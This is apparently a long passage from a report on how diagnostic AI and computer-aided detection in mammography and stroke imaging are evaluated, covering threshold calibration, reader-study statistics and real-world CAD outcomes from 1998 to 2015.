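Long follow-up can show that some examinations flagged only by the software were free of cancer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) identified 252 Norwegian examinations that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% for suspicion, that both readers had passed, and that were not followed by a cancer diagnosis for up to six years. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them. About 70% of the software's marks were on calcifications, small calcium deposits that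 are common in healthy breasts. The radiologists judged 56 of 60 examinations plainly negative when they had earlier mammograms for comparison, and 35 of 60 when they did not. They knew that none of these women had cancer, which must have made the marks easier to dismiss, but the difference suggests that earlier images are one source of the private information on which a reviewer's value depends. Because the sample contains only women who stayed free of cancer, it cannot show what share of software-only flags are false.

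### When the threshold stops fitting

After the test on old images, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's software to live screening at 12 sites run by two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024. The deployment covered 9,266 women and was silent, meaning that the software read each new mammogram but nobody involved in the woman's care saw the result.

The researchers had set the thresholds from the older data. After about two weeks they checked the recall rates, found them far too high, and raised the thresholds.

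| | Software, original threshold | First reader, same period | Software, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the change, service 1 barely met it, while service 2 was still more than five points above.

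None of this showed in the AUC, which was 0.98 in both the old data and the live data, scored in the same way. The AUC depends only on how cases are ranked. If a new X-ray machine raised every woman's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but many more healthy women would score above a fixed threshold. At service 2, using the original threshold would have led to 70 more recalls per 1,000 women than the first reader made.

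Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, since the data used to set the original thresholds were about eight years older than the live images. In the old data, the software had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one. Since then, the human readers had also become more specific, and the mix of women had changed.

The researchers had to raise the thresholds before any interval cancers had been recorded, so they did not know how many cancers the software would miss at the new settings. They could tell that a 12.3% recall rate was too high partly because human readers were recalling 5.3% of the same women, a comparison that a service without human readers would not have.

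Other programmes have had the same problem. In a British programme described by Ciurescu and colleagues, the manufacturer's preset threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, which local calibration reduced to 13.0%. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the recall rate. When Schurz and colleagues took thresholds set on images from GE machines in the Swedish data and applied them to images from Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% with one AI system and by more than 430% with the other two. Applying thresholds set on Philips images to GE images cut cancer detection by between 13% and 33%.

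Separate thresholds for each machine help, but not always enough. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. A single threshold flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines, where it missed 12 of 33 screen-detected cancers. With a threshold chosen for the Philips machines, the software still missed 8. Schurz and colleagues had found that their three systems performed better on Philips images than on GE ones, so performance depends on the pairing of software and machine.

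The Swiss results also contradict the favourable results from the NHS. Even with a threshold for each machine chosen on the test data, the software had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 87.7%, against 88.5% and 97.4% for double reading. The reference standard explains part of this gap, since Blum and colleagues followed women for only one year, which favours the readers. But follow-up has little effect on specificity, where the software was almost ten percentage points worse.

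Results vary widely. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 standalone tests covering 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890, but they estimate that a test in a new programme could plausibly give an AUC between 0.731 and 0.960. In an Australian cohort, the software reached 0.83 and the radiologists 0.93. Publication year explained none of the variation, so the tests published up to 2025 show no measurable improvement over time. Newer software may well be better, but a hospital can't assume so from an average of earlier products.

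### What A leaves open

A good standalone test can therefore establish A for one version of the software, at one threshold, on particular machines, among women whose images it can process. In the Aberdeen study, the software could not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. Even a fully autonomous service would need people to read those examinations.

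If the test also includes the original readers' decisions, it measures H on the same cases, which gives H − A and shows how far human and software errors overlap. An assistance study does not provide H − A, but calculating the oversight value also requires T − H, which a standalone test cannot provide.

These tests cannot measure T because nobody sees the software's output before deciding. When the Aberdeen readers did see it, they dismissed 96% of the flags that only the software had raised. No analysis of old images could have predicted that figure, or how many cancers were among the dismissals. Early CAD programs also did well when manufacturers tested them without readers, on cancers that readers had missed, but their results in clinics were disappointing.

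Simulations built on standalone results have to fill this gap with assumptions. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the software. People would have done 46% fewer readings before arbitration and 60% more in arbitration, and the cancers flagged would have risen from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at services that arbitrate every recall. Those figures count cancers flagged before arbitration. The arbitrators would have had more cases to review, many of them flagged only by the software, and could have dismissed some of the extra cancers.

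Hovda and colleagues made a similar calculation for autonomous triage. If the software had cleared 70% of the Norwegian examinations with no reader, sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%, because the 107 cancers that readers had found in those examinations would have been missed. This is a useful estimate of what unaided readers contributed on the examinations the software would clear, but it assumes that they would read the other 30% exactly as they did before. Screen-detected cancers would be more common in that 30%, at about 19 per 1,000 examinations instead of 6 in the full set, and the reader of each examination would know that the software had not cleared it.

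## Reader studies that compare doctors with and without the software

Researchers have to show people the software's output to learn what they do with it. In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret the same old cases with and without the software, and researchers score both sets of answers against the known outcomes. This gives H and T for the same readers and patients. Petrick and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explain that the agency generally asks for a reader study when a clinician has to interpret a product's output. Much of the evidence behind assistive products therefore comes from reader studies.

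### How a reader study works

In the most common design, called fully crossed, every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. Each reader, strict or lenient, is therefore compared with themselves. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, compare this design with one that uses a separate group of readers for each condition. In their example, eight readers who each interpret 134 cases twice (2,144 readings) provide as much statistical power as 20 readers, ten per condition, who each interpret 135 cases once (2,700 readings).

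A reader who sees a case twice may remember it, so most studies leave a gap, or washout, between the two sessions. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 multi-reader, multi-case studies of cancer on chest X-rays, CT and MRI. Most had a washout of one week to six months, and four reported no precaution against memory. Memory may matter less than researchers fear. In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), five expert readers interpreted one set of mammograms twice under identical conditions, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

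Four of the studies in the review had no washout because they used a sequential design, in which readers search the whole image unaided and commit to an answer, then see the software's output and may revise. In a concurrent design, the output is on the screen from the start, so readers can go straight to the marks. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled seven studies of lung nodules on CT. Software used as a second reader added an average of 78 seconds per scan and concurrent software saved 11, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

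Nearly all reader studies use enriched case sets, because at the American cancer rate a radiologist would have to read about 23,000 mammograms to see 150 cancers, and would have to read them all twice, once with the software and once without. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, an average of 49% of patients had cancer, and the median study had between five and six readers and about 160 cases. Readers often see only the images, without the patient's history or other tests. Petrick and colleagues defend these choices as a way to isolate the effect of the software and increase statistical power, but they accept that the resulting figures do not describe how well clinicians perform in practice.

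### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Two readers who interpret the same cases will tend to have good or bad luck together, so their scores are not independent. The standard method for handling this is the Obuchowski–Rockette model, which Hillis and Schartz set out in full. It describes the measured accuracy of reader j in condition i, usually an AUC, as a sum:

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average.
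- τᵢ is the effect of the condition, with or without the software.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the interaction: some readers gain more from the software than others. Its variance is σ²_TR.
- εᵢⱼ is error, with variance σ²_ε. It comes from the particular cases in the set and from readers' own inconsistency.

The estimated assistance gain is the average assisted score minus the average unassisted score. Rⱼ cancels, because each reader appears on both sides. With r readers, the variance of the estimated gain is:

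(2/r) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The three covariances describe how errors move together:

- **Cov₁** links the same reader's errors in the two conditions. A set of unusually easy cancers raises a reader's score both with and without the software. That luck drops out of the difference, so Cov₁ is subtracted.
- **Cov₂** links different readers in the same condition, since an easy set helps all of them.
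- **Cov₃** links different readers in different conditions. It captures the shared luck that has nothing to do with the software.

Cov₂ − Cov₃ is therefore the chance variation that readers share within one condition but not across the two. If the set happens to contain many cancers that the software marks well, every assisted reader benefits and no unassisted reader does. Adding readers can't remove this variation, so as r grows, the variance falls towards 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃) rather than zero.

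Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients, displayed in two ways. The error variance was 0.00080, Cov₁ was about 0.00034, and Cov₂ − Cov₃ was about 0.0001. The published confidence interval implies an interaction variance of roughly 0.0002. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 0.021 for the difference in AUC. Adding unlimited readers would reduce it only to about 0.014 if the patients stayed the same, while adding unlimited patients would reduce it to about 0.009 with the same five readers.

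An analyst can ignore one of these sources of variation by treating the readers or the cases as fixed. This makes a study look more precise but narrows its conclusion. To detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power and five readers, a similar study would need 126 cases if the result had to hold only for those five readers, 166 if it had to hold only for those cases, and 213 if it had to hold for new readers and new patients. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough for a result that holds for both. A hospital buying software needs that kind of result because it has its own radiologists and patients.

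Published studies often fall short of this. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) points out that when researchers pool sensitivity and specificity separately, their confidence intervals almost always account for the number of cases but not the number of readers, which matters a great deal when there are fewer than ten. Singh and colleagues warn that their pooled intervals are probably too narrow, because none of the lung studies published the paired data that a proper analysis requires.

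### Nineteen radiologists in Tuscany

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) tested an early CAD program on 120 mammograms that the Florence screening programme had passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women developed an interval cancer within two years. The cancer was plainly visible on the old mammogram in 11 of these cases, and the other 20 showed only minimal signs. Nineteen radiologists read the set unaided and then, one to two weeks later, with printouts of the program's marks.

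| | Unaided | With CAD | Two unaided readers (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 31 cancers | 32.2% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Sensitivity, 11 visible cancers | 50.2% | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Sensitivity, 20 with minimal signs | 22.3% | 30.7% | 35.7% |
| Recalls among cancer-free women | 16.9% | 23.9% | 26.1% |

For the last column, Ciatto and colleagues formed all 171 possible pairs of radiologists and counted a recall if either radiologist in a pair recommended one.

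The gain of ten percentage points depends heavily on how they scored the second session. They assumed that CAD could only add recalls. A case that a radiologist flagged in the first session counted as flagged in the second, whatever the radiologist then decided. A newly flagged case counted only if CAD had marked it. This follows the program's intended use, in which the marks prompt a second look and never cancel an earlier suspicion.

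CAD left 16 of the cancers unmarked. Across the 304 readings of those cancers, the radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times unaided but only 31 times with the CAD printouts, an apparent case of automation bias. If the study had counted the second-session readings unchanged, the radiologists would have flagged cancer in at most 202 of the 589 cancer readings, compared with 190 unaided, a gain of at most two percentage points.

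The scoring rule also makes ordinary inconsistency look like a benefit of the software. Radiologists sometimes change their minds about a mammogram for no particular reason, and the rule counts changes towards recall but ignores changes away from it. Even useless marks would therefore have produced some apparent gain in cancer detection, along with some extra recalls. The program had marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 cancer-free women, so most of these women could have been recalled this way.

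The published p-values are also hard to interpret, because the chi-squared test treated the 589 cancer readings as independent when they came from 31 women and 19 radiologists. Ignoring this clustering overstates the precision, but the test also ignored that the same radiologists read the same cases twice, which understates the precision.

Ciatto and colleagues estimated that CAD would raise the sensitivity of a whole screening programme by only about 0.9 percentage points, since most interval cancers are not visible beforehand. But they called the seven-point rise in recalls "fully acceptable". Among 100,000 women with the American cancer rate, those two figures would mean about six more cancers found and 7,000 more needless recalls. No screening programme would accept that exchange, so it is more sensible to conclude that recall rates from this test set do not carry over to a clinic.

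### A stroke study from 2026

Newer studies are usually better designed. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested software that outlines strokes on MRI scans. One of the researchers works for JLK, which makes the software. Four trainee doctors and one neuroradiologist interpreted 250 cases with and without the software, in random order and with four weeks between the two readings. The cases included 170 patients with strokes, 130 of which were hard to see because they were very small, or small and very recent. The other 80 patients had passing symptoms but no stroke on the scan.

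The study also gives the software's own results on these cases, and those of the reports that hospital radiologists had written at the time.

| On the 250 study cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers unaided (H) | 74.6% | 88.8% |
| Readers with the software (T) | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| Software alone (A) | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| Original hospital reports | 80.1% | 96.9% |

With the software, the average reader found 27 more strokes and raised four more false alarms. Used alone, the software would have found another six strokes and raised another 27 false alarms. In this study, the software helped readers substantially, and readers contributed mainly by dismissing its false alarms.

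But these results depend on the choice of cases. Across all 3,986 patients from whom the study cases were drawn, the hospital reports had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.6%, compared with 96.0% and 51.8% for the software. The software therefore found fewer strokes than the hospital's doctors in the full group, even though it found more than the human readers on the study cases. The researchers had picked strokes that people find hard to see, but sampled them so that the software's accuracy stayed close to its usual level. As a result, human sensitivity was 18 points lower on the study cases than in the full group, while the software's was only two points lower. The panel that decided the true diagnoses had read the hospital reports, which somewhat inflates their measured accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

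The gain also varied widely among the five readers. The neuroradiologist's AUC rose by 0.16 and the others' by between 0.04 and 0.08. Without the neuroradiologist, the average gain would drop from 0.079 to 0.059. Jeong and colleagues used the Obuchowski–Rockette method but do not state whether they treated readers as random. A paired t-test on the five gains, which allows for new readers but not new cases, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.14 and a p-value of about 0.02. Their published p-value is below 0.01, which is lower than the Obuchowski–Rockette method would give for these gains if it treated readers as random, so they probably treated the five as fixed. The gain is very likely real, but its size for other doctors is uncertain.

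### The same trial's cancers, with and without readers

Two studies of mammography CAD show how poorly a test of the software alone can predict its value to radiologists. Both used images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), an American trial in which radiologists worked without CAD.

*Assessing the stand-alone sensitivity of computer-aided detection with cancer cases* (2012) tested two commercial programs, iCAD's SecondLook and R2's ImageChecker, on 161 cancers from the trial. On the digital images, each program marked 119 cancers (74%), while the trial's radiologists had found 69 (43%). The study concluded that CAD could improve cancer detection, which seems reasonable given that each program marked 50 more cancers than the radiologists had found.

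Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, then gave the programs to radiologists. Fourteen used the iCAD program and 15 used the R2 program, each on a set of 300 cases, half of them cancers. They rated each case unaided and then again after seeing the marks. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with both programs, and neither change was statistically significant. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, gives the other averages:

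| | Software's sensitivity | Readers' sensitivity, without and with CAD | Readers' specificity, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCAD | 0.75 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.89, then 0.87 |
| R2 | 0.73 | 0.51, then 0.53 | 0.87, then 0.86 |

The iCAD program marked about 112 of the 150 cancers, and the average radiologist flagged about 74 unaided. The program must therefore have marked at least about 38 cancers that the radiologist had missed, yet with the marks the radiologist flagged a net of only about three more. According to Yee, the radiologists left their rating unchanged in roughly 98% of cases.

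The radiologists had some reason to ignore the marks. In the standalone study, the iCAD program put an average of 2.6 false marks on each digital case. At that rate, a radiologist in ordinary American screening would see around 500 false marks for every cancer the program marked. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss nearly all marks will also dismiss many of the correct ones.

Four of the 14 iCAD readers and four of the 15 R2 readers did improve significantly, which is more readers than one would expect by chance. Cole and colleagues found no link between improvement and experience. Ciatto and colleagues had also been unable to use radiologists' unaided sensitivity to predict who would gain most. In the model's terms, the interaction between reader and software is real, but neither group could explain it.

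### Reading in a laboratory and in a clinic

People in a reader study know that their decisions will not affect patients. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur's group tested whether this changes their performance. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. Their average performance had been significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they had differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). Reader studies may therefore understate how good radiologists are and overstate how much they differ from one another.

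Soh and colleagues object that those radiologists could use CAD in the clinic but not in the laboratory. If CAD made as little difference as it did in the DMIST study, its absence from the laboratory would explain only a small part of the gap.

In their own experiment, by contrast, ten Australian screen readers each reread about 200 old mammograms from their own clinical work. The readers' overall scores tended to be higher than in the clinic, apparently because they caught more cancers. Individual readers' scores changed significantly in four of 15 comparisons, and all four went up. Agreement between test and clinic, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had earlier mammograms for comparison and 0.69 when they did not. Agreement between two readings under identical test conditions was only slightly higher, at 0.77.

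The higher sensitivity may be partly an artefact of case selection. In most sets, the same reader had missed about half of the cancers in the clinic, a far higher share than usual. Readers will catch some of these missed cancers on a second look even if the laboratory setting has no effect on how they read. The agreement figures are more informative, and they suggest that test sets reproduce clinical decisions reasonably well for groups of readers who have the earlier images.

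Disease prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, also differs between reader studies and clinics. A radiologist who expects half the cases to be cancers has good reason to recall women on weaker suspicion than one who expects fewer than one in a hundred. The Tuscan radiologists, reading a set in which a quarter of the women had cancer, wanted to recall 16.9% of the cancer-free women when reading without CAD. Dutch radiologists flagged only 1.7% during everyday screening. Differences in images and national habits explain some of this gap, but probably not all of a tenfold difference. In the DMIST sets, where half the cases were cancers, unaided specificity was 87% to 89%, compared with 92% in American practice, though some of the cancer-free DMIST cases had benign findings that are easy to mistake for cancer.

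The evidence on prevalence is mixed. In the Australian sets, about one case in ten was a cancer, many times the normal rate, yet specificity was barely different from that in the clinic. Few experiments have varied prevalence on purpose, and most stopped well short of the half-and-half mix common in reader studies. AUC reveals little about the effect of prevalence on readers because it does not depend on their threshold.

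Ciatto and colleagues argue that such distortions matter little for a comparison because they affect assisted and unassisted reading alike. That holds only if the software helps equally in the test and in the clinic, which is doubtful. Alert readers in a test overlook fewer cancers, so there are fewer for the software to catch and the gain looks too small. Readers who lack the patient's history start from a lower H, so they have more room to improve and the gain looks too large. High prevalence also means that the software's marks are correct more often than they would be in a clinic, so following them helps more often. These biases could cancel out or add up, and a reader study alone cannot show which. Researchers could later compare reader studies of mammography CAD with its results in routine practice.

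### Subtracting a standalone result

An MRMC study therefore estimates T − H under test conditions. A person makes the final decision in both arms, so the design does not measure A. Some studies, including Jeong's and Cole's, also report the software's own accuracy on the same cases. Because the patients and software version match, T − A can be calculated by subtraction, but it is less trustworthy than T − H.

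One reason is that software designed to assist may not produce output that could serve as a decision. The CAD program in the Tuscan study marked 82% of the cancer-free women. If every mark counted as a recall, the reviewer would look indispensable, but nobody would run a screening service that way. A company seeking autonomous use would choose a stricter threshold. Readers would then see fewer false marks and might take the remaining marks more seriously, so the T measured with the old output would no longer apply.

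Laboratory effects may at least partly cancel in T − H, because the same people work under the same artificial conditions in both arms, but they do not cancel in T − A. Software gives the same output for an image in a laboratory as in a clinic, while radiologists in a laboratory become more or less careful, lose access to earlier images, or recall patients more readily. If radiologists perform worse in the laboratory, T − A will understate what they contribute in practice.

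T − A is also harder to estimate precisely than T − H. Each reader's general ability, Rⱼ, cancels in T − H but remains in T − A, because the software's score does not depend on the reader. In the stroke study, the assisted readers had sensitivities between 84.7% and 95.9%, and the software had 94.1%. The average difference is −3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +2 when only the variation among the five readers is counted. The same readers and cases showed a 16-point gain from assistance, but they are not enough to determine whether the reviewers raised or lowered the software's sensitivity.

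Finally, T exists only for the cases in the set. In the stroke study, these were mostly cases that people find difficult, and the software had the higher sensitivity on them. For the other 3,700 or so patients, the hospital reports and the software's output are on record, but no assisted reader looked at the scans.

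## Mammography CAD in everyday practice, 1998 to 2015

The first mammography CAD program went on sale in the United States in 1998. Ten years later American radiologists were using CAD on most screening mammograms, so researchers could compare the early tests with results from ordinary clinics. The tests had suggested a large assistance gain, T − H, but the biggest studies of routine screening found little or none.

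### The evidence behind the 1998 approval

R2 Technology, a company in Los Altos, California, made a program called the ImageChecker M1000. The FDA approved it on 26 June 1998 for one narrow use. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the radiologist first reads the mammogram in the usual way, and the program then marks places that may deserve a second look, so that fewer signs of cancer go unnoticed.

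In its announcement, the FDA (1998) said the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed and that the other half looked benign. An FDA advisory panel had endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

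One of the studies behind the approval was published in full two years later. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected 1,083 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis at 13 facilities. In 427 cases they also had the woman's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had cleared. Panels of radiologists reviewed these earlier images blind and judged that 115 warranted a recall. The CAD program marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%.

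Burhenne and colleagues calculated that the original radiologists had detected 427 cancers and missed 115, a sensitivity of 79%. CAD correctly marked 89 of the missed cancers, and they concluded that it "could have potentially helped" to reduce the misses by 77%. If radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their sensitivity would have been 95%.

The FDA's more modest figure of "almost 88" fits the same sort of calculation. If radiologists find 80 cancers in 100, overlook ten, and act on every correct mark among those ten, they will find 87.7. The FDA's figure was therefore probably a projection rather than a count of cancers that radiologists found while viewing the marks. Wong, speaking for the developer in SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, openly made this kind of projection, saying that radiologists missed about 20% of detectable cancers and that the system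 could potentially recover about 80% of those.

No radiologist in the study had to decide what to do about a CAD mark on one of the missed cancers. To find out whether CAD would cause more false alarms, Burhenne and colleagues measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed it. The rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, which they took as good news. But radiologists who act on extra marks should recall at least a few more women, so a rate that did not rise might also mean that the radiologists were ignoring the marks.

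Other researchers also estimated CAD's benefit by running it retrospectively on missed cancers. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) projected a gain in sensitivity from the program's marks on 177 missed cancers. The RSNA press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) based its headline on a retrospective finding that the software marked 71% of missed cancers.

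### Medicare payment and rapid adoption

American clinics were slow to buy CAD until insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

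Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimate the total at over $400 million a year. Clinics earned the fee whether or not the CAD marks changed the radiologist's decision.

### Early studies in working clinics

The first large clinical study seemed to confirm the projections. Freer and Ulissey tested CAD on 12,860 women at a centre in Plano, Texas, and published the results in 2001. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at the CAD marks and could add to that decision. With CAD, the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which is about 150 more recalls, or 19 for each extra cancer. The share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%, which implies that all eight extra cancers were early-stage. Freer said in CancerNetwork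 that no other new method had increased the centre's detection rate by 20% at once.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technical review, adds that CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers. So the radiologist and CAD both found 32, the radiologist alone found nine, and CAD alone found eight. These counts omit an important row of the joint table of human and software errors, which is any cancers that CAD marked but the radiologist dismissed. The radiologist rejected 97.4% of the marks. If any of those were on real cancers, the women had no biopsy and their cancers are not among the 49.

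The design favours CAD in two other ways. The second look can add detected cancers but never remove any, as under the scoring rule in the Tuscan reader study. A radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may also search less carefully the first time, which lowers H and makes the gain look larger. Morton, Whaley and colleagues used the same read-then-reread design on 21,349 mammograms in *Screening mammograms*, but a larger sample does not remove either problem.

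When a study compares periods before and after CAD was introduced, its unaided readings come from a time when radiologists had no CAD to rely on. David Gur's group made such a comparison in 2004. They found no significant change in recalls or cancer detection, according to Yee in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*.

### Before and after CAD at seven facilities

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined 429,345 screening mammograms performed between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, and used cancer registries to find the women diagnosed within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities started using the ImageChecker during those years.

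| | 36 facilities that never used CAD | 7 facilities before CAD | The same 7 with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

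After the seven facilities adopted CAD, they recalled more women, and their biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose and they found very slightly more cancers, but neither increase was statistically significant. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, around eight times as many recalls as in the Texas study. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences in patients and radiologists, the AUC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). An accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

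The drop in AUC is the most striking of these figures but perhaps not the most reliable. The simplest ROC model assumes that suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. Under that model, the sensitivity and specificity at the seven facilities correspond to an AUC of 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 after it. This would mean that the radiologists could tell cancers from normal breasts about as well as before but had lowered their threshold, which they could have done without CAD. The published drop comes from a more detailed model that also uses data from the 36 other facilities, so it depends on how well the adjustments made the two groups of facilities comparable.

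According to Yee, CAD's defenders objected that only seven centres used CAD, that it covered only 7% of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read with and without it. The before-and-after comparison largely avoids the last problem, since the patients and radiologists at the seven facilities changed little. The small numbers are a more serious problem. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 3.51 to 4.98 per 1,000. A real gain of 10% or 15% would fit those data. Fenton and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity properly. The increase in recalls, by contrast, is far too large to be due to chance.

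### One reader with CAD against two readers

Britain's screening programme already used two readers, so researchers there compared double reading with a single reader using CAD. In the CADET II trial, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The main comparison therefore used the roughly 28,000 women whose mammograms were read both ways.

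Double reading found 199 cancers, and a single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a difference of about 140 recalls. The trial's conclusion was that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

The trial's sensitivities of 87.7% for double reading and 87.2% for single reading with CAD are too high because they leave out cancers that both methods missed. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, report that both methods found the same 170 cancers. Double reading found 29 others and single reading with CAD found another 28, and the trial used the sum, 227, as the total number of cancers. Azavedo and colleagues also note that each reader had at least six years of experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Azavedo and colleagues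 rated the evidence as insufficient to show that one reader with CAD is as accurate as two readers.

CADET II also had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it did not measure how much CAD contributed. Azavedo and colleagues cite evidence that a second reader raises cancer detection by 5% to 17%. If that held in the trial, one unaided reader would have found between 170 and 190 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between 8 and 28. But this assumes that readers search as hard when paired with a second reader as they do when working alone. The trial's second conclusion, that CAD could improve detection by single readers, depends on this kind of indirect estimate.

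An American rebuttal to Fenton appeared in the same year. Matthew Gromet, of Charlotte Radiology, reviewed 231,221 mammograms from a practice that had used both double reading and single reading with CAD. One reader with CAD had a sensitivity about nine percentage points higher than the first of two readers, and 2.4 points higher than the two together (90.4% against 88.0%). Yet the practice found fewer cancers per 1,000 women with CAD than with double reading, 4.20 against 4.46. Dividing each detection rate by its sensitivity implies that the double-reading group had more cancers to find, about 5.1 per 1,000 women against 4.6 in the CAD group. Because the groups differed somewhat, it is hard to credit the gain in sensitivity to CAD.

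### The 2011 follow-up and the dispute over sensitivity

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, a later, larger study by Fenton's group, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women between 1998 and 2006. According to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*, 25 of the 90 facilities used CAD. CAD was again associated with lower specificity (odds ratio 0.87, where 1 means no difference) and a lower positive predictive value (0.89), with no significant change in sensitivity (1.06).

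Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee that the data were out of date and that CAD had improved greatly since 2006. Levman (2013) raised a more technical objection in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, arguing that both of Fenton's studies had measured sensitivity in a way that hid the benefit of CAD.

In this argument, a hypothetical clinic finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women are diagnosed after a normal result and before their next screen. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The clinic then installs CAD and finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited until the next screen, which brings its measured sensitivity to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. Before CAD, the clinic was also missing cancers like those 100, but the study counted them as correct normal results because nobody diagnosed them within the year.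 If they are included, the clinic's original sensitivity was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. CAD has therefore raised true sensitivity by nine points, but measured sensitivity by less than two.

Levman's arithmetic is correct. A 12-month follow-up causes the same problem in standalone tests, because cancers that readers missed stay hidden until a later screen. But Levman also concludes that CAD was successfully assisting in breast screening, which doesn't follow, because a study that could have missed a benefit is not evidence that there was one.

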